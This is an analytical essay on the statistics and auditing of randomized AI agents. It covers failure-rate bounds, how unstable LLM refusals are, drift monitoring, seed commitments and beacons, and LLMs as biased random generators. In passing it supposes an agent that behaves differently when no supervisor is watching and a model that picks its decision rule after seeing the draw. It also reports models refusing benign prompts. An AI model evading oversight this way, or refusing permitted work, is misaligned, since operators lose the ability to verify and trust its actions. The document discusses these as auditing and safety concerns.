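For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require companies to use this "rule of 3" for side effects that no patient had in a trial.

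Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. At 100 trips a day, the delivery agent would need three days for the first test and 82 years for the second. Any failure increases the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies learned policies from their behavior alone, calculates that showing a rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two.

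These figures apply to deterministic agents too. If testers pick situations at random from those the agent will meet, the 3/*n* rule covers the overall failure rate whether or not the agent randomizes, because each run either fails or doesn't. Randomness requires more testing when particular situations matter, such as a crossing outside a school. One run in each of 1,000 situations shows which actions a deterministic agent takes there, if the testers can recreate each situation exactly. If the agent randomizes, showing that it takes a forbidden action less than 1% of the time in each situation requires 299,000 clean runs. Lucas and colleagues warn that randomness hinders evaluators of image classifiers for the same reason.

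Testers can avoid much of this work if they can make the agent take a chosen action. Suppose the agent uses a certain shortcut on one trip in 1,000. Testers would have to wait about 299,000 trips to see it use the shortcut 299 times, but they could force it to do so in only 299 trips. If none of those trips fails, the shortcut fails less than 1% of the time and so causes failures on fewer than one trip in 100,000. The second figure depends on the agent using the shortcut as rarely as its designers think.

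When harms are rare, a clean record of ordinary length is weak evidence of safety. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result should shift belief from one harm rate toward half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set of harmful requests, a clean result makes a rate of 1% about 14 times less likely relative to 0.5%, but makes 0.1% only 1.3 times less likely relative to 0.05%. Even with 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two when the rate is below about one in 70,000.

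Making a test better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones helps more than making it longer. Kaur imagines a red-team procedure, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behavior, that succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% on a safe one. One failed attempt then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts if the rate in question is 0.1%. A procedure that succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

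Researchers can also make failures more frequent and estimate the original rate from the results. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this for language models, and its main estimates came within a factor of three of the measured rate in 30 of 35 cases. Each of those cases had at least five observed failures, so the comparison doesn't show that the method works for failures too rare to observe.

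### How often language models change a decision

Researchers usually can't tell in advance how likely a language model is to refuse a request, so they estimate it by sending the request repeatedly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model classified each answer as refusal, compliance or partial compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received answers in more than one of these categories.

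Part of that variation came from the judge. At temperature zero, one model gave identical text with all five seeds for 154 requests, and the judge still labelled 9 of them inconsistently. Counting partial answers as refusals also lowers the average share of requests with mixed results from 25% to 11%. In a closer look at one model, decisions varied most where the line between harmful and harmless was unclear. By Larsen's measure, 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were.

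Newer commercial models also vary in whether they refuse the same prompt. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, screened six of them in August 2026 at their default settings. Whenever a model refused a benign or merely controversial prompt, Jordan sent the prompt four more times in fresh conversations. There were about 4,500 such cases, and in 399 of them the model refused at least once and answered at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 9 of the 399 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 144.

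Other decisions show similar variation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked each of four models three times who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes posted online. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, had agents investigate up to 50 invented transaction alerts and decide whether to escalate each one, dismiss it or investigate it further.

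| Study | Decision | Runs per case | Cases where the decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen, temperature 0 | Whether to refuse a harmful request | 5 | 5–12% |
| Larsen, temperature 1 | Whether to refuse a harmful request | 5 | 13–24% |
| Jordan | Whether to refuse again after one refusal | 4 | 9% |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Who is at fault in a dispute | 3 | 4–13% |
| Khatchadourian, hosted models | What to do about an alert | 3 | 18–32% |
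| Khatchadourian, local models with tools | What to do about an alert | 8 | 0–14% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because more runs give a decision more chances to change. Khatchadourian illustrates this with a system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. It has a 73% chance of giving the same answer in all three of three runs, but only a 43% chance of doing so in all eight of eight.

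Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because for one model the majority of three answers matched the majority of all 20 answers 95% of the time. That is a reasonable standard for ranking models, but not for ruling out harm. By the exact version of the 3/*n* rule, three refusals out of three are consistent with a compliance rate of up to 63%, and 20 out of 20 with a rate of up to 14%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled each prompt up to 100 times and found that estimates of the failure rate stabilized after 20 to 50 samples. But even 50 samples without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

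Lowering the temperature usually makes a model's decisions more consistent, but it doesn't always make them safer. In Broadwater's tests, one small model's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at temperature one. The failure rate of another model fell from about 8% at zero to 3% at 0.8. Most of this second model's failures at zero were gibberish, which may not matter to someone worried only about harmful answers.

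A model that gives consistent verdicts over repeated runs may still change them when the input changes slightly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that telling the same story from a different point of view changed 24% of verdicts, far more than asking again did. Graders are also sensitive to wording. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording the grader's instructions moved one model's measured rate of harmful answers from 13% to 38%. If wording can change the result that much, a small statistical margin of error doesn't show that the result is reliable.

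An agent can reach the same decision in different ways, and some safety requirements concern what it does before it decides. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the consistency of an agent's outcomes and actions separately. In Khatchadourian's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 82% of alerts, but used its tools in the same order on only 44%.

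The strongest recent models still perform inconsistently on difficult work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of software engineering, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once in five runs on 36 tasks, but in all five runs on only 15. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 47 and 9 tasks, respectively. These are failures of skill rather than safety, but they show that one successful run is poor evidence of reliability.

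### Watching for drift

An operator who relies on stated odds has to check that the agent follows them. If the delivery agent should go fast on a third of its trips, it will usually do so on 24 to 43 out of 100. An agent that had drifted to 40% would still fall in that range about three times in four. The operator needs about 400 trips to have an 80% chance of noticing the drift. If the chance of a dangerous action doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the operator needs about 10,000 trips to have the same chance of noticing.

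Frequent checks bring false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will report drift about once every 20 days when nothing has changed. The operator can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but will then notice real drift later.

Small samples from language models are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how models respond to pseudoscience, asked GPT-5.1 Chat to score a statement about human genetics. The model refused in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 in a later round. A gap at least that large would appear about 45% of the time even if the probability of refusal had stayed the same.

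Monitors should compare answer frequencies rather than single answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sent three models the same prompts again days or weeks later. Two Claude models gave the same answer about 98% of the time, but the third model did so only 86% of the time. That model ran at temperature one, where its answers often differ anyway, and its average position had barely moved, so a monitor that flagged every changed answer would have raised many false alarms. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's study don't refer to a fixed version, so the model behind a name may also change without notice.

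Correct frequencies don't prove that an agent is randomizing. It could take the fast route on exactly a third of its trips but choose the ones that no supervisor is watching. The operator can compare the frequencies by hour, by district and by whether anyone was watching, but each group has fewer trips, so drift takes longer to detect. It is quicker to record every draw outside the agent's control and compare it with the action that followed, because one mismatch is enough to reveal a deviation. Auditors need the same record to replay a single decision.

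### Randomizing only among actions that pass

Designers can certify actions in advance by listing, for every situation, those whose risk is acceptable. If the agent draws only from that list, safety depends much less on the odds of drawing each action. A biased random number generator, a leaked seed or a change in sampling temperature then can't raise the risk of a single decision above that of the riskiest action on the list. Teichteil-Königsbuch's method gives a weaker guarantee because it limits the probability of failure over all draws together, which still depends on the agent using the right odds.

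Risks that are acceptable one at a time can add up, so designers also have to check whole runs. A model checker can do this by assuming that the agent always picks the most dangerous action it is still allowed. Suppose the delivery agent may take only actions with at most a 10% chance of an incident, so it can take the slow route in any weather but the fast route only when it is dry. Over three trips, the risk of an incident is at most 23% if the first trip is dry and 5% if it is wet, however the agent chooses among these actions.

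The test reduces reward because the agent can no longer mix in actions that fail it. When half of all trips are wet, the agent earned 7.6 per trip by sometimes going fast in the rain. With a ceiling of 10%, it earns 7. When the agent can't see the weather, the fast route always fails the test, so it has nothing left to randomize and earns 4 instead of 6.

A higher ceiling can recover part of the loss if the agent has options of intermediate risk. Suppose a third route earns 6 and causes an incident on 20% of wet trips. With a ceiling of 20%, the agent can go fast when it is dry and flip a fair coin between the third route and the slow one when it is wet. It then earns an average of 7.5 per trip and meets the operator's limit of 0.1 incidents per trip. Meeting that limit still depends on the odds, but an error in them can add fewer incidents. If the agent always took the most dangerous route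 the ceiling allows, it would average 0.15 incidents per trip, compared with 0.3 if it could also go fast in the rain.

Certifying each action separately interferes less with other reasons for randomizing. A lottery among patients can exclude those whom the treatment would probably kill and still give the rest a fair chance. Against an opponent, however, designers have to be careful about what they certify. If the owner of the two-gate warehouse requires each guard post to limit the loss to 3 whatever the attacker does, only the post at the rich gate qualifies. The guard then always stays there, and the owner loses 3 instead of an average of 2, because the benefit of randomizing comes from using both posts. Certifying each action suits harms that an action causes by itself, such as danger to the guard at a particular post.

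Each action a policy might take in a situation needs its own tests. For a deterministic policy, which takes only one action there, 299 runs without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the policy draws from 20 actions, showing this for all 20 together with 95% confidence takes about 600 runs without a failure for each action, or about 12,000 in total.

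A language model can produce too many answers to certify in advance, so developers have to screen each one after the model drafts it. Suppose 5% of drafts are harmful, and a filter passes every harmless draft but misses one harmful draft in 100. If the system redraws until a draft passes, about one answer in 1,900 is harmful, so a user who keeps asking can still get one.

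## Auditing a random decision and answering for it

Testing can show how often the delivery agent takes the fast route, but not whether a particular fast trip resulted from a properly made random draw. Suppose the agent knocks down a pedestrian on such a trip. The operator says that under the approved policy the agent takes the fast route with probability 1/3, and that the draw came up "fast". An auditor must establish that the agent used those odds, that it drew "fast" and acted on the draw, and that nobody repeated the draw until they got the result they wanted.

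The result of a random decision is almost no evidence of whether the decision was made properly. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues (2017) imagine a decision that depends on a coin biased to land heads 99 times in 100. Nobody can show that a decision based on tails was improper, because about one flip in a hundred should land tails. A corrupt official could pick the rare result and call it luck. A computer makes this easier because it can try millions of draws in minutes until it finds the wanted result. An operator who wanted the agent to go fast on ten particular trips would need about 59,000 tries on average.

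### Replaying the draw

Kroll and colleagues recommend that software compute all its random choices from one recorded seed. For example, the delivery agent's program could combine the seed with the trip number to produce a number between 0 and 1, and go fast if that number is below 1/3. If the log gives 0.21 for the disputed trip, the auditor can rerun the program with the same seed and trip number and check that it produces 0.21.

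The software for the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards about 50,000 immigrant visas a year, took random numbers from the computer's operating system and apparently kept no record of them, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same winners. Some applicants suspect that the government favors certain people, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who think the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the State Department to announce incorrect results at first.

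A successful replay shows that the result follows from the code, the inputs and the seed. It doesn't show that the operator chose the seed honestly, since the operator may have tried thousands and logged only the last. The log may also be false. Anyone with access to an ordinary log file can rewrite it, so organizations often send sensitive records to a separate, restricted system.

### Sealing the seed in advance

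A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The operator feeds the seed and a random opening key into a one-way function and publishes the short result, from which nobody can recover the seed. After a dispute, the operator reveals the seed and the key, and anyone can run the function again to check that they produce the published result. Finding a different seed and key that produce the same result would take an impractical amount of computing.

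A commitment proves that the seed hasn't changed since the operator published the result. But if the operator already knew the next day's customers, it could have tried seeds until one produced a timetable it liked, then committed to that seed. The operator therefore has to commit before it knows the cases.

Even then, the operator might cheat by changing the order of the cases. If the next three draws are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, and the 0.2 selects the fast route, the operator can get a certain parcel onto that route by sending it second. Fixing the order in advance prevents this, as does computing each draw from a trip number that the operator can't change.

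Revealing a sealed seed can also expose future routes. If one seed covers the whole year and the operator reveals it after an accident in March, anyone can work out the routes for April. With a separate sealed seed for each day, the operator can reveal one without exposing the routes for other days.

Two other tools let the operator answer for one draw without revealing the rest. The first, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement about sealed data is true without disclosing the data. The operator seals its policy, the inputs and the result, then proves that applying the policy to those inputs gives that result.

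The other tool is a verifiable random function. The operator holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each trip number, the secret key produces exactly one random-looking number and a proof that anyone can check with the public key. The operator can disclose Tuesday's number without revealing Wednesday's, and it can't pass off a different number as Tuesday's. But it may have tried many keys before publishing one, and it can calculate every future draw.

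Kroll and colleagues suggest a version of the visa lottery that uses both commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. Long before the draw, the State Department would publish a commitment to its software. It would also seal the applications, and then prove, without revealing applicants' details, that the software picks the announced winners from those applications. The scheme wouldn't by itself stop officials from adding fake entries and giving any visas those entries won to people they favored. Preventing that takes further methods, which researchers have developed for electronic voting.

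### Letting someone else supply the seed

An operator can avoid suspicion by using a number it doesn't control. A public randomness beacon publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals, and NIST runs the best-known one. If the operator announces that it will use the number NIST publishes at noon, it can't try out seeds beforehand.

People then have to trust NIST, and some don't. In 2007, it standardized a random number generator that very likely contained a secret weakness the US National Security Agency could exploit. A cheat can rig a physical draw by loading dice, or by chilling some of the balls in a lottery machine and picking out the cold ones. Physical draws can also be biased without any tampering. The 1969 US draft lottery, which drew birthdays, favored some months over others.

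A beacon's number is public, so anyone who knows the rule can work out the result as soon as the number appears. That is fine for a lottery that ends at that moment, but a thief could use the number to learn which warehouse gate the guard has left open. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend mixing several sources. The delivery operator could seal a secret number on Monday and combine it with a beacon number from Tuesday and the trip number. The operator would seal its secret before it could know what NIST would publish, and NIST wouldn't know the secret, so they could rig the result only by working together.

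An operator who dislikes a result could still claim to have lost the opening key and ask for a new draw. The rules should specify in advance what happens if the key is lost, and the outcome should be one the operator wouldn't want.

| Method | What it proves | Who could still cheat | What an early leak reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged seed | The result follows from the code, inputs and seed | Whoever picks the seed or keeps the log | Every draw from that seed |
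| Sealed seed | The seed has not changed since a known date | An operator who knew the cases before sealing it | Every draw from that seed |
| Verifiable random function | Each trip number has only one possible draw | An operator who picks the key or trip numbers to suit itself | Every draw made with that key |
| Public beacon | The operator did not pick the seed | Whoever runs the beacon | Every draw that uses the leaked number |
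| Beacon plus sealed secret | The operator did not pick the result alone | The operator and the beacon's staff together | Nothing until the beacon number is out |

An employee of the US Multi-State Lottery Association installed software on the system that controlled the Hot Lotto draw, and used the leaked information to buy winning tickets. The numbers would still have looked random to everyone else. An auditor therefore has to find out who could have known the seed before the draw, as well as whether a replay matches.

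Whether the operator may know the outcome in advance depends on why it randomizes. A warehouse owner can safely know where the guard will stand tomorrow. Someone who runs a lottery shouldn't know the winning places in advance, because he could give them to his friends.

### A draw that onlookers can check

Few people can check a cryptographic proof. The organizers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss a policy question, have looked for a method that anyone can follow. They usually invite people at random and then use software to select a panel from the volunteers, with quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. This software is hard for volunteers to check.

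*Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, 2021) proposes that organizers publish an anonymized list of 1,000 panels that meet the quotas, numbered 000 to 999, and then draw the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines in public. A volunteer on 80 of the panels can see that she has an 8% chance of being chosen. Organizers in Michigan ran a similar draw in 2020.

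Limiting the draw to 1,000 panels hardly affects fairness. Across 11 real selections, the best version of the method lowered the least likely volunteer's chance of being chosen by at most 0.21 percentage points, compared with the fairest possible draw.

But onlookers still can't tell whether the organizers put the right panels on the list. Suppose a panel of two needs one man and one woman, and the volunteers are three men and one woman. The woman is certain to be chosen, and each man has a one-third chance. Someone who saw only the list might suspect that the organizers had rigged it in her favor. To rule that out, they would have to check the quotas and the program that made the list.

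De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, make every panel that meets the quotas equally likely, so nobody has to choose the odds once the quotas are set. The rule is easy to explain, since organizers could follow it by drawing panels at random until one meets every quota. Doing this literally would take far too long, but their program gets the same result faster and handled 78 of 86 real selection problems.

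Redrawing is harmless here because the organizers announce the rule for rejecting a panel before any draw, and the rule depends only on the quotas. However, even if every valid panel is equally likely, people don't all have the same chance of being chosen, because someone who fits into few valid panels will rarely be picked. The Sortition Foundation, which works on such selections, says it may be worth accepting slightly less fairness for a method that is easier for the public to understand.

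### Language models are poor dice

An auditor also has to know what generated the random choice. If a language model runs the delivery agent, the simplest approach is to tell it to choose "fast" one time in three, though models often interpret such an instruction correctly but don't choose at the requested rate.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini models to act as a security patrol. The prompt told the model to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit the patrol. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server D about once in a thousand. An attacker who learned this pattern would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a patrol that followed its instructions.

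Changing the temperature didn't fix such biases. Some depend on the order of the options in the prompt, and later training seems to make them worse. When asked for a random digit, one model put 66% of its probability on a single digit. Before it was trained to be an assistant, it had put between 5% and 14% on each digit.

Broader tests gave similar results. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten models failed on all 15. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 answers to each of 448 random-choice tasks. A model failed a task only if correct random sampling would produce so large a mismatch less than once in 10,000 times. Even by this lenient standard, GPT-5.4 passed only 15% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, with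 reasoning turned off. No model passed more than 40%.

The language of the prompt can also change the odds. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models, when asked to flip a coin, gave nearly even results in one language and mostly one answer in another. A test in English may therefore reveal little about the odds for people who use other languages.

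Newer models may do better, but designers don't need to wait for them, because ordinary software can draw the number. Gu and colleagues found that capable models are good at using a random number they are given. For example, given 0.639 and a list of seven colors, a model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and correctly picked the fifth color.

Letting the model write its own program for the draw is less reliable. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the programs gave nearly the same results on every run, possibly because the environment that ran the code reset the seed each time. Telling the model to take a seed from the clock helped, but an older model sometimes didn't follow this instruction, and requests made almost simultaneously could still give biased results. Gu and colleagues suggest an external generator that keeps its state between requests.

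The model also has to fix its rule before it receives the random number. If the number is 0.4, "go fast below 1/3" and "go fast between 1/3 and 2/3" both give the fast route a probability of 1/3, but only the second rule selects it. A model that received the number first could choose its rule to get either route, and an auditor who checked only the odds would find nothing wrong. The safest arrangement is to keep the approved odds, the rule and the draw in ordinary code, and give the model only the result.

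### Why the same seed can give a different answer

Some operators will still let a language model make the choice by sampling its words. Saving the seed doesn't guarantee that a rerun will make the same choice, because the model's probabilities can differ slightly between runs. Suppose the software writes "fast" whenever the number generated from the seed is below the model's probability for that word. If the number is 0.7000 and the probability is 0.7001, the agent takes the fast route. If a rerun with the same seed and prompt puts the probability at 0.6999, the agent takes the slow route.

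Rounding can cause such differences, for example when a server processes a request alongside others. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the effect can be large enough to invalidate benchmark results. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that setting the temperature to zero, fixing the seed and processing one request at a time still doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. The provider may also have changed the model since, though *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" with each answer to help users notice.

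An agent that uses tools is even harder to replay. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund, which may read the customer's messages, retrieve the refund policy and look up the order. If the order record has changed by the next day, the agent may reach a different decision. Reusing the same seed controls how the software samples words, but it can't restore the earlier record or undo a connection timeout.

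An auditor may be unable to get the model to write the same text again, so the operator should save what the model received and wrote, including its instructions, the documents it retrieved and the results from its tools. If ordinary code made the random draw, the auditor can still recompute it exactly.

### The judge's coin

Even a perfect audit shows only that the draw was honest, and people may still object to deciding by chance. *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) describes a case, taken from the psychologists Gideon Keren and Karl Teigen, in which a New York City judge tossed a coin to decide whether someone would spend 20 or 30 days in jail. Critics objected to the coin toss rather than the length of the jail term, because deciding that way offended "this society's commitment to rationality".

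Shao replies that the criticism confuses two ideas of rationality. In everyday use, a rational choice follows from careful reasoning about the options, while in decision theory it is the choice with the highest expected utility. There can be good reasons to draw lots even when there is no reason to favor the option drawn. For example, a hungry donkey between two equally good piles of hay has an excellent reason to toss a coin, because it then gets to eat.

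This reply works when two patients need the only dose, because one of them has to go without, but it doesn't help the judge. If no reason favored 30 days over 20, nothing justified the extra ten days, and the judge should have imposed 20. If the reasons supported a sentence in between, 25 days would have equaled the coin toss's average and left nothing to luck.

Shao also argues that tossing a coin can reduce regret, since people who toss one tend to blame a bad result on luck. Suppose a diner is 51% sure that restaurant A is better than restaurant B, and that a meal is worth 10 at the better one and 5 at the other. Choosing A is worth 7.55 on average and tossing a coin 7.50, so the coin is the better choice if it lowers expected regret by more than 0.05.

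Feeling less responsible because a coin decided may comfort a diner, but it is a poor quality in someone who decides for other people. A judge who feels less responsible may take less care over the options or the odds. Shao claims only that a coin reduces the feeling of responsibility, not responsibility itself. Harvey Dent, a villain in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, tosses a coin to decide whether to kill people, and almost everyone would still blame him for the killings.

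Someone also has to choose the coin and decide what each side means. The philosopher Eugene Chislenko argues that this creates a regress, because tossing a coin to settle those choices would raise the same questions again. An auditor can treat these choices as the human part of a random decision and ask who made them and why.

### Duties to give reasons and keep records

In the United States, according to Kroll and colleagues, constitutional due process requires the government to apply general rules, not rules it designed for one person. A lottery can satisfy this requirement if everyone goes through the same procedure with odds set by the same rule. A sealed copy of the software helps prove that this happened.

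The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically once the relevant rules take effect. It will also entitle people affected by some of these systems to an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

A useful explanation of a random decision would give the reason for drawing lots, the odds and how they were set, and evidence that the draw was honest, rather than just saying "the computer chose at random." The injured pedestrian could then challenge each part separately. She might accept that the draw was honest but argue that the operator should never have included the fast route.

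Missing records can count against an operator in court. Under US federal rules, if a party loses electronic evidence by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and meant to keep it from the other side, a court may presume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party. Kroll and colleagues compare such a party to an agency that can't or won't open its own commitment. But the rule covers lost evidence, so it helps little against an operator who never recorded the draws. Whoever approves a random policy should therefore require a record of every draw as a condition of using it.

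### Who answers for an unlucky draw

Even if the audit confirms that the odds were the approved ones, the draw wasn't rigged, and the agent followed it, the people who approved the policy still have to answer for the fast route, because they decided that the agent would sometimes take it. Over 1,000 trips, they could expect about 333 fast trips and 100 incidents. They knew that the agent would probably hit some pedestrians, though not which ones, so they can't defend the route merely by saying that it came up by chance.

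But the bad result doesn't make their decision worse than it was before the draw. If another operator approved the same policy for the same streets and its agent drew "slow", both made the same choice and deserve the same praise or blame, although only one has an injured pedestrian to compensate.

Compensation can depend on harm instead of fault. The two routes are equally good for the operator if it loses 20 points per incident. If fully compensating the victims takes more than that, the operator would do better by always taking the slow route. If the operator doesn't have to pay, it keeps the gain from randomizing while the pedestrians bear the loss.

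Responsibility shifts if someone interfered with the draw. A supervisor who redrew until "fast" appeared chose the fast route, and should answer for it as if there had been no draw. An engineer who set the odds wrongly is harder to judge, because the agent might have gone fast even with the correct odds.

Suppose the engineer entered 1/2 instead of 1/3, so that the agent went fast whenever its number was below 0.5. If the log shows 0.21 for the disputed trip, the agent would have gone fast under the approved probability too. If it shows 0.41, the agent went fast only because of the mistake. Without the number, the auditor would know only that the mistake caused one in three fast trips.
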